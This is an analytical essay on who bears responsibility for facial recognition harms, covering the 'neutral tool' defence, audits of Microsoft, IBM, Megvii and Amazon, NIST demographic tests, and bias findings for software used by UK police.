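Blaming one person for a harm doesn't reduce the blame that others deserve. A robber is fully responsible for a robbery, but a friend who lent him a gun knowing what he planned is also responsible. How much blame the friend or a developer deserves depends on what they knew and whether they could have refused, which for a developer varies from one sale to another. A company that keeps supplying a police force after learning that its officers use the software to search for former girlfriends is more to blame than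 one that supplies a force with no record of abuse.

Miller notes that weapons companies use the neutrality thesis to escape responsibility for what their products do. But he argues that if a technology has no value of its own, the engineers deciding whether to build it must weigh its likely good uses against its likely bad ones. A developer who relies on neutrality has therefore accepted a duty to do this weighing. Miller considers expected misuse a weaker reason not to build something than a bad value in the thing itself, because good uses can outweigh the misuse.

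Peterson and Spahn imagine a source of safe, clean energy that everyone knows nobody will ever use, and they deny that inventing it would improve anything. By the same reasoning, a developer defending facial recognition has to show that people do use it for good, not just that they can.

### A broom, a knife, a gun and a computer

The defence that a tool can be used for good or bad applies to nearly every product. Stark (2019), in *Facial Recognition is the Plutonium of AI*, points out that even plutonium has good uses, such as powering instruments aboard space probes. If having good and bad uses were enough to exempt a product from restrictions, anyone could buy plutonium. Because the defence applies equally to brooms and plutonium, it cannot show which products need rules. That decision has to be based on the differences between them.

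| Product | Range of uses | People one user can affect | Can the victim notice? | Seller's control after sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broom | Narrow | One at a time | Yes | None |
| Kitchen knife | Narrow | Usually one or a few | Yes | None |
| Gun | Narrow | From one to dozens | Yes | None |
| Computer | Almost unlimited | Potentially millions | Often not | Some, through updates and online accounts |
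| One-to-many face search | One function, finding out who somebody is, with many purposes | Everyone in the database or in front of the camera | Rarely | High if the seller runs the searches, low if the customer does |

Face search differs most from the hand tools in how many people it reaches. In *The Case for Banning Law Enforcement from Using Facial Recognition Technology* (2020), the philosopher Selinger and the law professor Hartzog compare it with fingerprinting. Police usually need a person's cooperation, or something the person has touched, to get a fingerprint, but they can photograph faces from far away and in groups. Selinger and Hartzog cite Government Accountability Office figures that the FBI could search about 640 million photographs and held 145 million fingerprint records. The photographs included driving licence and passport pictures, so many of the people in them had never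 been suspected of anything.

A person whose photograph turns up in a search may never find out, as the Florida drug case suggests, whereas someone hit with a broom knows about it and can usually say who did it. This matters for the claim that users are responsible, because victims cannot hold a user responsible for something they never discover. Selinger and Hartzog (2019), in *The Inconsentability of Facial Surveillance*, argue that people also cannot sensibly consent to risks they have no way of seeing.

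The computer is the closest of the four comparisons because, as with facial recognition, one person can use it to harm many people without their noticing. But computers do so many things that restricting their sale would disrupt almost all modern work, whereas a police force without face search would lose one method of investigation.

Sellers' control depends on how they supply the product. Smith observed that a company can control a complete service much more tightly than off-the-shelf parts that other firms build into their own systems. A developer whose customers run the software on their own machines therefore resembles a knife maker more than AWS or PimEyes does, but it has more reason to be careful before the sale because it will have little control afterwards.

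The developers' defence is stronger for facial recognition than for guns in one respect. A gun can kill directly, while a facial recognition search only produces a name, and somebody must act on that name before anyone is hurt. The user therefore has a real chance to prevent harm, but the seller also has to consider what its customers usually do with the names.

### The case against facial recognition in particular

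In *Facial Recognition Is the Perfect Tool for Oppression*, Hartzog and Selinger call facial recognition "a menace disguised as a gift" and argue that no set of rules could make it safe enough. Part of their case is that cameras are already everywhere, governments already hold photographs with names attached, and people cannot easily hide or change their faces. Adding software to these cameras and photographs is cheap, and it turns footage of strangers into a record of named people. Kaplan (2023), in *To be a face in the crowd*, similarly argues that facial recognition ends the anonymity of video surveillance and lets whoever runs it build detailed profiles.

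Better accuracy would not answer this objection. Selinger and Hartzog write that accurate systems might be more dangerous than inaccurate ones, because people in power would find them irresistible and use them more often. Citizens who expected the government to identify them might stay away from a protest or a place of worship, even if nobody misused the footage.

In *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity*, Hartzog claimed that even benign uses accustom people to being identified by machines, which weakens resistance to the next use. Hartzog and Selinger therefore called for a ban on both government and private use. In *What Happens When Employers Can Read Your Facial Expressions?* (2019), they allowed that good policies might one day justify lifting the ban, then added, "But we doubt it."

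Hartzog and Selinger's case rests on a prediction about how institutions behave, which evidence can test. The American municipalities that banned government use of one-to-many search did not stop residents from unlocking their phones with their faces. People can evidently accept one use and reject another, at least for a few years. It is harder to know whether such limits last, and the case is strongest where cameras and databases are already in place and only a policy prevents their use.

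Stark, who worked at Microsoft Research when he wrote his essay, goes further and finds fault with how the technology works. The software reduces faces to numbers, then compares and ranks them. He argues that societies have long constructed race by measuring and ranking human bodies, so the technology would push even a society without racism towards it. He calls facial recognition "intrinsically socially toxic, regardless of the intentions of its makers", and says that perfect accuracy would not change this. He sees little benefit to weigh against the harm, since passwords and other methods can confirm identity well enough. He would ban nearly all uses, with tightly regulated exceptions such as a device that helps blind people recognise others.

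If Stark is right, facial recognition itself is not neutral. But his argument fits facial analysis better than recognition. Software that sorts faces by sex or race imposes categories on people. A phone that checks its owner's face against one stored picture doesn't sort anyone into a group, although its error rate may still differ between groups. Several of his examples, such as a photo filter that lightened users' skin, neither identify anyone nor guess a trait. His plutonium comparison is more persuasive as a model for regulation. Governments permit a few valuable uses of a dangerous material under strict control without first deciding whether the material is evil.

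Daniel Castro of ITIF, an American technology policy think tank, told VentureBeat that facial recognition could help police departments that are trying to correct their own bias and improve relations with marginalised communities. "I think the tool is neutral in that way," he said. He accepted that it could make those problems worse but did not think it necessarily would.

Castro is right that nothing in the software compels a police force to discriminate. Selinger and Hartzog, however, are concerned with how likely discrimination is, given the history of surveillance of minorities and the temptations of a cheap system. A technology that could reduce bias may still increase it in most places that adopt it. Calling the technology "neutral" does not help to decide between the two positions, because that requires evidence about actual police forces.

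### Harm without a bad user

The premise that harm comes from people using the software badly leaves out the many injuries caused by error. A stalker who looks up a stranger's name is misusing facial recognition, but the wrong person can also suffer when somebody uses it for a good purpose. Rite Aid, for example, wanted to catch shoplifters, a reasonable aim for a shop. According to the Federation of American Scientists, its staff acted on false matches, confronting customers and in one case searching an 11-year-old girl.

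A false match is more like a brake that fails or a medical test that wrongly diagnoses cancer than like a stabbing, the usual comparison, because a person who stabs somebody has normally meant to. People would not accept a brake manufacturer's reply that cars can be used for good or bad. They would ask how often the brakes failed, whether the manufacturer knew and what it had told its customers.

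The Australian Privacy Foundation's *Large-scale facial recognition is incompatible with a free society* (2020) explains that false matches do so much damage because users almost always act on a match by arresting or otherwise intervening against the person it identifies. A false match would hurt nobody if the system were used to hand out cash prizes. As it is, the mistake harms someone who did not buy the software, choose the threshold or agree to the search.

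A false match is more dangerous when police have to act on it quickly. Selinger and Hartzog quote Clare Garvie, a researcher at Georgetown University, on what could happen if a police body camera wrongly identified someone as a threat. The officer would have only an instant to decide whether to draw a gun, with no time to check the match.

Users cause many of these errors too. Selinger and Hartzog describe investigators who had no usable picture of a suspect and searched with a photograph of the actor Woody Harrelson instead, because he resembled the descriptions. No developer could make that search reliable, though one could make software that warned against it. The officers may well have had good intentions, so "misuse" is not quite the right word, but they were careless. Responsibility for an error may lie with the developer who trained the software on too few kinds of face, the officer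 who trusted a poor picture, or both. Each case has to be examined separately, and the developer's general reply that tools are neutral does not help establish who was responsible.

### What a ban would give up

Defenders answer that a ban would also hurt people. The Ploughshares Monitor's *The "plutonium of AI"* (2019) reports that some people who see legitimate police uses, such as finding a missing child, want regulation rather than a ban. This is a strong reply, because if the law prevented a search that would have found a child, the child's family would be harmed, and a count of false arrests would not include that harm.

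The benefits of one use do not justify another. Suppose, with invented scores, that phone unlocking is worth +50, searches for missing children +20 and live scanning of streets −30. The total is +40, so banning the technology entirely would be a loss. Banning only street scanning would raise the total to +70. A developer who defends street scanning by citing the total is counting benefits that would exist without it.

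The sum works only if a government can end one use and keep the others, and critics say this is not always possible. According to an essay carried by Stanford CIS, an internet law centre at Stanford University, the most advertised benefits require the same pervasive surveillance that causes the harm. Smith's own examples support this. He imagined software recognising a missing girl as someone walked her down a street, but a camera can do that only by scanning everybody else on the street. The same cameras could follow anyone the government chose, which was one of the dangers he described.

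Other benefits are easier to separate from surveillance. Smith also imagined a phone app that tells a blind person which colleague has just come into a meeting. The app would need pictures of the user's acquaintances but no national database. Searching advertisements to find trafficked teenagers is an intermediate case, because it requires no street cameras but may depend on a large collection of strangers' photographs.

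The good uses of facial recognition are a sound reason not to restrict phone unlocking or aids for blind people. Anyone who proposes a ban must also say which uses it would end and how valuable they are. But the good uses give a developer no reason to keep supplying a police force that it knows ignores its advice, or to keep quiet about how often its software makes wrong matches.

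## Independent tests of commercial products

In the spring of 2017, the documentation for the facial analysis services of Microsoft, IBM and Megvii did not include how accurately they guessed a person's sex. None of the three companies gave results on any standard set of test photographs, and the terms of use for Face++, Megvii's service, disclaimed any warranty of accuracy. For *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), computer scientists at the MIT Media Lab and Microsoft Research, sent the same photographs to all three services and counted the mistakes. Their figures are out of date because all three companies replaced the software within months, but they began the dispute over whether the errors were the developer's fault.

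### 1,270 members of parliament

The existing test sets were of little use for comparing groups because most of the people in them had light skin (79.6% in IJB-A, a US government set, and 86.2% in Adience). Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments had many women, and the countries' populations are near opposite ends of the range of human skin colour. The portraits were public and free to reuse, and most were well lit, which made the test easy for the software.

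Buolamwini and Gebru labelled the faces by skin type instead of race, because people in one racial category can have very different skin, and the categories vary between countries. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-type scale that dermatologists use to judge the risk of skin cancer. Three people, including both researchers, labelled the portraits, and a dermatologist made the final decision. The researchers counted types I to III as lighter and types IV to VI as darker. They labelled sex based on names, titles such as Mr or Ms, and appearance.

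| Group | Share of the portraits | Microsoft errors | Face++ errors | IBM errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3% | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 25.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 100% | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

Two of the three products got the sex of darker-skinned women wrong about a third of the time, compared with half the time for a coin toss. All three were almost perfect for lighter-skinned men.

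An average can hide a gap like this. IBM's 12.1% is the average of its error rates for four groups, weighted by group size. In IJB-A, only 4.4% of the people were darker-skinned women and 59.4% were lighter-skinned men. With that mix of faces, the same four error rates would average about 5%.

Image quality cannot account for the whole gap. The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and the members had a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's product made no mistakes there on men or on lighter-skinned women, but it misjudged 23.8% of darker-skinned women. The researchers could not establish what else caused the gap, because the companies had not disclosed their training data. They suggested that skin colour itself might matter less than face shapes, or ways of presenting as a man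 or a woman, that were rare in the training photographs.

The test had other limits. It allowed only two sexes, as the products did, and the Fitzpatrick scale it used for skin type distinguishes pale skin more finely than dark skin. It also covered only facial analysis, not facial recognition.

### After the companies were named

The researchers sent their paper to the three companies in December 2017, with the company names removed, and published the names in February 2018. That August, *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) tested the companies' new versions on the same portraits, along with Amazon's Rekognition and Kairos's product, which the first study had not included. The table gives the difference in error rate, in percentage points, between the groups for which each product did worst and best.

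| Company | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii (Face++) | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4 |

Error rates fell most for darker-skinned women, by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Overall error rates also fell, so the companies did not have to make their products worse for one group to improve them for another.

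It is harder to say how much of this the publicity caused. IBM and Microsoft mentioned the study when they announced their updates, which suggests it had some influence. But Raji and Buolamwini had no 2017 figures for Amazon or Kairos, so nobody can tell whether those companies had improved more slowly or not at all. The three named companies may also have tuned their software to this kind of portrait. The researchers had not given them the photographs, but *Gender Shades* contained enough detail for a company to rebuild the set.

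The speed of the repair, whatever the motive, counts against the claim that users are responsible for how the technology performs. Customers of Microsoft and Megvii could not have retrained the networks, but the companies did so in about seven months. They could also have run the same test before selling the products.

As chief executive of Kairos, Brian Brackeen wrote in 2018 that developers had trained their software on too few people of colour. His warning also applied to Kairos's own product, which misclassified 22.5% of darker-skinned women in the test.

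Collecting better training data can create a problem of consent. IBM later built its Diversity in Faces collection from photographs that people had uploaded to Flickr without knowing that a company would use them this way. Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) later warned that a well-meant audit can harm the people it is supposed to protect, particularly when the data are as sensitive as faces.

### Congress and 25,000 arrest photographs

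In July 2018, the ACLU tested Amazon's facial recognition software, Rekognition. *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018) describes how the organisation loaded 25,000 public arrest photographs into the software and searched them for every sitting member of the House and Senate. At Amazon's default similarity threshold of 80%, the software matched 28 of the 535 members to photographs of other people. An outside expert checked the results. The test cost $12.33.

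The test was a one-to-many search for people who were not in the database. Comparing 535 legislators' faces with 25,000 mugshots takes about 13.4 million comparisons, so 28 false matches is a rate of roughly one in 480,000. Even at that rate, the search matched about one legislator in 19 with a stranger's mugshot.

Nearly 40% of the false matches in the ACLU's test were of people of colour, who made up 20% of Congress. If every member had been equally likely to produce a false match, a share that high would have occurred by chance less than 2% of the time. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation. The software may have been less accurate for darker skin, or the arrest photographs may have included a large share of Black people. Because people tend to resemble others of their own ethnic group, Black legislators would then have had more lookalikes to match, even if the software treated every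 pair of faces alike. The ACLU did not publish its test data, so other researchers could not separate the two causes. Whichever cause explains the result, the risk of a false match is the same for a Black suspect whose face the police search against a similar database.

### Was the threshold too low?

Amazon first objected to the test's confidence threshold. A spokesperson said 80% was acceptable for "photos of hot dogs, chairs, animals" but not for identifying people, and that the company advised police to use at least 95%, according to Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018). The next day, Matt Wood of AWS recommended 99%. Amazon also repeated the test with a larger set of photographs and reported no false matches. Wood added that police almost always use the software to narrow the field before a person makes the decision, according to extracts in the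 Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018).

Amazon was right on the narrow question of what the software can do. In 2020 the consumer technology website Comparitech ran a similar test with 530 members of Congress, 1,429 British politicians and four different sets of 25,000 arrest photographs. At a confidence threshold of 80%, Rekognition wrongly matched an average of 32 of the Americans and 73 of the British, or about 6% and 5%. At 95% and above it wrongly matched nobody. The racial pattern persisted as the threshold rose, however. Six of the 12 politicians with false matches at 90% or more were not white, although 12 people are too few to support a firm conclusion.

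Neither the ACLU nor Comparitech could measure how many true matches a stricter threshold would miss, because they had put no photographs of the politicians in the database. Amazon was able to measure this, but gave no figure with its claim of zero errors.

Amazon's conduct weakened its objection. The company had chosen the 80% default. The ACLU (2018) pointed out that Amazon had raised its recommended threshold from 80% to 95% to 99% within 48 hours. The ACLU also pointed out that a guide to searching arrest photographs, which Amazon had written with the Washington County sheriff's office in June 2017, used 85%.

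In January 2019, Washington County was the only publicly known police customer, and its spokesperson told Gizmodo, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold." Amazon's documentation also allowed police to use a threshold below 99% when a longer list of possible matches would help them.

That spring, reporters spent two days with the county's deputies. The Daily Herald's *How Amazon's facial-recognition technology is supercharging local police*, a reprint of their *Washington Post* article, explains how the threshold had disappeared. Chris Adzima, the analyst who built the county's search page, had removed the confidence scores and made the page return five faces for every search. He said that when a search returned no faces, deputies wondered whether they had done something wrong. Deputies could also search with an artist's sketch, which Amazon said did not break its rules.

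The ACLU's 80% setting, which Amazon had called too loose, was stricter than the one Amazon's best-known police customer used. At 80%, the software returned no match for about 95% of the legislators, whereas Adzima's page would have returned five wrong matches for every legislator.

Wood's point about human judgement is a better reply, since no officer reviewed the results in the ACLU's test and a false match does not by itself mean an arrest. But a deputy who sees five faces without scores lacks the information that Amazon told police to rely on. Adzima removed the scores, so the county bears much of the responsibility. Amazon shares that responsibility because it sold a service that let him remove them and publicised the county's work.

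### Is facial analysis a fair test of recognition?

When Raji and Buolamwini published Amazon's 31% error rate in January 2019, Wood replied at greater length. In AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, he called the paper misleading and argued that:

- Facial analysis and facial recognition are different tools, with different technology and training data, so errors in one are no measure of the other.
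- The researchers had tested an outdated version.
- They had not stated a confidence threshold.
- Amazon could not reproduce their result, and its own tests contradicted it.

The first objection is correct but limited. ITIF's *Note to Press* (2019) complained that nearly all the news coverage had confused the two tools, which it called "as different as apple trees and apple sauce". Raji and Buolamwini gave grounds for this complaint by writing that they aimed to expose weaknesses in "facial recognition products".

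On 3 April 2019, 26 researchers answered Amazon in an open letter. They included Yoshua Bengio, who had just won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Anima Anandkumar, formerly of AWS, according to Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition*. The researchers wrote that bias in one system is "cause for concern in other", especially where the police are the customer, as quoted by Make Tech Easier. This modest claim is sound because developers build both gender classification and facial recognition software by training networks on collections of faces, and a collection with few dark-skinned women could weaken either. Amazon therefore had reason to test its recognition product for the same fault, although the gender results could not show that the product had it. Later that year, NIST tested other companies' recognition software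 and found differences between groups.

Amazon was also right that the version was old. The researchers tested it in August 2018, and on 21 November the company announced better "age, gender, and emotion attributes" in AWS's *Amazon Rekognition announces updates to its face detection, analysis, and recognition capabilities* (2018). The 31% figure therefore described what customers had been using a few months earlier, not what Amazon was selling in January 2019.

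The complaint about confidence is weaker. Raji and Buolamwini took whichever sex the software rated more likely. When IBM repeated their test on its own product, it reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, against their 16.97%. But IBM had counted only answers in which its software was more than 99% confident. In the 2017 study, IBM's confidence scores were close to 100% for lighter-skinned people and ranged down to about 75% for darker-skinned women. A strict threshold would therefore have excluded more of the darker-skinned women, including many of those the software got wrong. The remaining answers would look accurate, but the product would have given no answer for the people excluded.

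Amazon's own tests don't settle the matter either. Wood said the company had used more than 12,000 photographs, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and had found no significant difference in accuracy. He gave no error rates. He also grouped people by ethnicity, and a category such as "South Asian" includes both light and dark skin, so good results for some members could hide bad results for others. In a separate test of recognition, Amazon searched for parliamentary portraits among a million other faces and found no false matches at a 99% threshold. This is useful evidence about false matches, but Washington County did not use that threshold.

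Outsiders had no independent results to check these claims against. Amazon had not entered Rekognition in NIST's tests, and said that its cloud system could not run outside AWS. A NIST official told the *Washington Post* that other companies with similar systems had taken part. Amazon said it was redesigning parts of the service so that it could do so too.

The main demand of the letter's signatories was that Amazon stop selling to the police because, as VentureBeat quotes them, there were "no laws or required standards" to protect civil liberties. This objection did not depend on the gender results, so better error rates would not have met it. Wood's only answers to it in the post were Amazon's recommendations and its power to suspend customers.

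### Newer software and a different pattern

Government laboratories now run much larger tests than any of these on the recognition products that police forces buy. Academic researchers have meanwhile turned to multimodal language models, new general-purpose systems that accept pictures as well as text. A user can ask one whether two photographs show the same person.

In March 2026, Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, in *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, gave nine multimodal LLMs pairs of faces and asked them to rate from 0 to 100 how likely each pair was to show the same person. They treated the answer as a similarity score. One model gave only two different answers, so they dropped it. The other eight included FaceLLM-8B, the only one trained specifically on faces.

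They measured each model by its equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common. Guessing would give 50%. The best model, FaceLLM-8B, had these rates on two standard sets of photographs:

| Group | IJB-C | RFW |
|---|---|---|
| African | 4.7% | 35.3% |
| White | 5.5% | 27.9% |
| East Asian | 4.3% | 21.2% |
| South Asian | 4.0% | 29.1% |
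| Everyone | 5.1% | 29.5% |

White people had the highest error rate in five of the eight models on IJB-C, but African people had the highest in all eight on RFW. The researchers attribute the general drop in accuracy on RFW to its smaller number of images, which averaged fewer than four for each side of a comparison, compared with about 20 in IJB-C. It is less clear why the order of the groups changed.

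One reason for caution about the older audits is that *Gender Shades* and its sequel both relied on a single set of portraits. The large gaps they found were real for those portraits, but another set might have given gaps of a different size or even a different order.

A small gap in error rates between groups can also be misleading. On RFW, Ovis1.5 had the most even false match rates across ethnic groups of the models tested, but its equal error rate was 49%, about the same as random guessing. A buyer who considered only fairness could therefore choose a product that was unreliable for every group.

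The benchmark covers small models that anyone can download, none with more than 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Öztürk and colleagues found these models still too slow and inaccurate for practical use, and did not test the much larger commercial models. They also used one wording for every question, and a different one might have changed the scores.

### From an error rate to a harm

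Audits like these are good evidence of what a developer could have known. The ACLU spent less than the price of a large pizza on its test, and Buolamwini and Gebru used free photographs, so a company with Amazon's or IBM's resources can't easily argue that it couldn't have foreseen such errors. After an audit names its product, the company can't say it was unaware of them.

Estimating harm takes more than an error rate. For false matches in police work, the sum would be roughly:

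people wrongly stopped = searches × chance that a search points to an innocent person × chance that officers act on it

An audit measures only the middle term, and only for the photographs and threshold it used. The ACLU's figure was about 5%, with clear portraits and an 80% threshold. It might have been higher with blurred pictures from a shop camera. If the system had always returned five faces, as Adzima's did, the figure would have been 100% whenever the suspect was missing from the database.

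The sum also leaves out people whom the software identifies correctly for a bad purpose. Buolamwini (2019) wrote in *Amazon should halt use of facial recognition technology for policing*, her reply to Amazon's criticisms, that such services "can be abused regardless of accuracy". According to written testimony to the House Oversight Committee, narrow technical standards could lead to "checkbox certification", in which a developer passes a test and then calls its product safe and fair, whatever its customers do with it.

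The last term, how often officers act on a wrong result, can come only from police records, and Washington County's were sparse. Deputies ran more than 1,000 searches in 2018, and officials said the software had led to dozens of arrests. Deputies and public defenders told the *Washington Post* that nobody had yet challenged an arrest there over a mistaken match. But deputies did not have to mention a search in their arrest reports, and when the newspaper asked for the records, it received nine case reports that mentioned one.

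## Government tests of accuracy across groups

The audits of Microsoft, IBM and Amazon showed that software that guesses people's sex makes more mistakes on some groups than others, but not whether software that identifies people does too. NIST, the US standards institute, published the first large study of this question in December 2019. Developers voluntarily send NIST their algorithms, and NIST runs them unchanged on photographs from government files. Developers may submit prototypes that no customer can buy.

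Grother and colleagues ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers for that study, using 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs were American police mugshots and pictures taken for visas, for immigration applications and at border crossings. Only the mugshot files recorded race. Because the others recorded just country of birth, the researchers used 24 countries with little long-distance immigration, where birthplace is a reasonable guide to ethnicity.

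### What NIST found in 2019

| | False matches | False non-matches |
|---|---|---|
| Usual size of the difference | 10 to over 100 times | Less than 3 times |
| Origin, outside the mugshots | Highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, lowest for Eastern Europeans | In border photographs, higher for people born in Africa and the Caribbean |
| Race, in mugshots | Highest for American Indians, raised for Black and Asian people | Highest for Asian people and American Indians, lowest for Black people |
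| Sex | 2 to 5 times higher for women | Often higher for women, with many exceptions |
| Age | Higher for children and old people | Often higher for younger people |

These patterns come mostly from one-to-one matching. One-to-many searches usually had them too, but Idemia, NEC, Aware, Toshiba, Tevian and RealNetworks had submitted search algorithms with little or no difference in false matches between groups. NEC's was also the most accurate algorithm NIST had tested on many measures. A search algorithm has an advantage here because it can measure how strongly a face resembles everyone else in the database. If a face scores fairly high against thousands of strangers, the software could discount its top score.

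Most developers had not removed the differences, and the tests gave them little reason to. Grother and colleagues wrote that developers who entered the tests mainly wanted to reduce missed matches overall. But NIST had been giving the makers of one-to-one software figures on group differences since 2017, so these companies could not claim in 2019 that they were unaware of the problem.

### One threshold, two false match rates

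A hundredfold difference in false matches can come from a modest difference in scores. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pairs of strangers in group A get an average similarity score of 0.30 and pairs of strangers in group B an average of 0.40. In each group the scores form a bell curve with a standard deviation, or typical spread, of 0.10. The false match rate at threshold T is the share of the curve above T:

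false match rate = 1 − Φ((T − average) / 0.10)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

| Threshold (invented) | Group A | Group B | B's rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1 in 740 | 1 in 44 | 17 |
| 0.70 | 1 in 31,600 | 1 in 740 | 43 |
| 0.80 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 31,600 | 110 |

Raising the threshold reduces false matches for both groups but increases the ratio between their false match rates. The ratio can therefore be 110 at a setting where false matches are rare for everyone and 17 at one where they are common, so it should be quoted with the rates behind it.

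An operator could equalise the rates by setting group B's threshold 0.10 higher. But in a police search, somebody would have to guess the ethnicity of an unknown face, and the software would probably miss more true matches in group B. According to Grother and colleagues, the vast majority of systems use one fixed threshold for everybody. They criticised academic studies that compare groups' missed matches at the same false match rate, because this hides the differences in false matches that a fixed threshold produces.

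NIST now publishes such figures for each one-to-one algorithm on its web page *FRTE Demographics*, whose results it last updated on 5 March 2025. It sets each algorithm's threshold to give three false matches in 100,000 comparisons overall. It then measures the false match rate in 50 groups, defined by five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes, and divides the highest rate by the lowest. There is no industry-wide figure for how far the gap has closed. In 2019 Grother and colleagues declined to average across algorithms, comparing this to averaging the temperatures of Montreal and Miami. Tests of the products that British police use show the progress more concretely.

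### The Metropolitan Police's software

In July and August 2022, staff from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, photographed 405 volunteers, mostly film and television extras, with some teenage police cadets. The volunteers also walked repeatedly past police cameras in London and Cardiff. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) compared their faces with about 178,000 custody photographs, divided equally between the sexes and between Asian, Black and White people. The software was NEC's NeoFace V4, which the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police were using. The table covers live scanning. Its last three columns count volunteers with at least one false match, and the headings give the size of each group.

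| Threshold | Passes in which the software recognised a listed volunteer | Asian (98) | Black (111) | White (170) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.56 | 94% | 8 | 22 | 3 |

At a threshold of 0.56, the software falsely matched one in five Black volunteers and one in 57 White volunteers. Real watchlists were far smaller than the one in the test, so false matches on the street would be much rarer. Mansfield estimated one false match for every 6,000 people passing, with a watchlist of 10,000 and a threshold of 0.60.

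Mansfield judged the system equitable at thresholds of 0.60 and above, because the differences there were not statistically significant, and advised police to stay in that range. However, with slightly looser settings for detecting faces, seven volunteers had false matches at 0.60, and all seven were Black or Asian. If ethnicity made no difference, all seven would be Black or Asian about 1.5% of the time. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence of a difference, because it combines two groups after the result is known, but seven people are too few to establish that the groups are equal. The software also recognised Black women in 83% of passes and everyone else in 90%, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

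In the retrospective searches, NeoFace ranked the right person first for every photograph. The Office of the Policing Chief Scientific Adviser reported this as "no demographic performance variation" in *Operational testing of facial recognition technology*. But the result covered only people who were in the database. When a suspect is missing from the database, the scores that matter are those against strangers. Mansfield found that 11 Black volunteers had reached 0.56 against strangers, compared with four Asian and two White volunteers.

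### The national search tool

British police forces share a tool for searching about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database, and use it for about 25,000 searches a month. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives test results for the tool's software, version 5.5 of a product from the German developer Cognitec. The laboratory reused photographs of 401 of the 2022 volunteers. The table shows how often a search for someone not in the test database returned at least one false match.

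| Group | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 0% | 0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| Black women | 0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| White women | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| White men | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |
| Everyone | 0% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 13.1% | 32.6% |

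As in the invented example, the ratio and the amount of harm move in opposite directions. At 0.80, the false match rate for Black women was about 100 times the rate for White women. At 0.70, it was only about five times as high, but nearly three quarters of searches for Black women returned a stranger. At 0.90, there were no false matches, but the software found the right person in 98% of searches for Asian people, 91% for White people and 87% for Black people.

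A false match puts a stranger in the database at risk, usually someone from the same group as the person in the picture. The laboratory estimated who these strangers would be if police searched for each group in proportion to its arrests, with a threshold of 0.70. White men made up 69% of the arrests it used but 29% of the top-ranked false matches. Asian men made up 7% of the arrests and 27% of the false matches, while Black women made up 1% of the arrests and 9% of the false matches. The laboratory also found that the mix of people police search for can affect who appears in the results more than bias in the algorithm does.

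The Home Office's *Summary* (2025), published with the results on 4 December 2025, described the bias as occurring "in a limited set of circumstances". It did not give the threshold police were using, but said their setting found the right person in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's figures, the success rate was 99.0% at a threshold of 0.80 and passed 99% only at lower thresholds. Police were therefore probably using a threshold of about 0.80 or less, where the differences between groups were large.

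### What police and the government did

Police chiefs had known about the bias for more than a year. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, citing internal documents, that the chiefs received the laboratory's findings in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold enough to greatly reduce the bias, but reversed the decision a month later after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%.

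That is a far bigger drop than the laboratory's tests would suggest. In those tests, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 reduced correct matches from 99.8% to 91.9%. Either most of the leads police lost were false, or their photographs were so much worse than the laboratory's that true matches also scored low, or both. Cognitec did not choose the setting. The police knew the lower threshold was less fair and went back to it because it produced more names.

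The Home Office updated the algorithm in 2021, and its own tests in 2022 had already found more false matches for women than for men and differences between racial groups, according to Wilding and Boffey. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, learned of the bias only in late November 2025. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator sooner.

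The Home Office responded that a trained operator and an investigating officer must both check every match, and that police must find other evidence before acting. The laboratory tested only the algorithm, so its figures do not measure how often police acted mistakenly. The Home Office also bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia and asked the police inspectorate to investigate, and police reissued their guidance. In November 2026, the Home Office announced new legal safeguards and an independent watchdog in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*.

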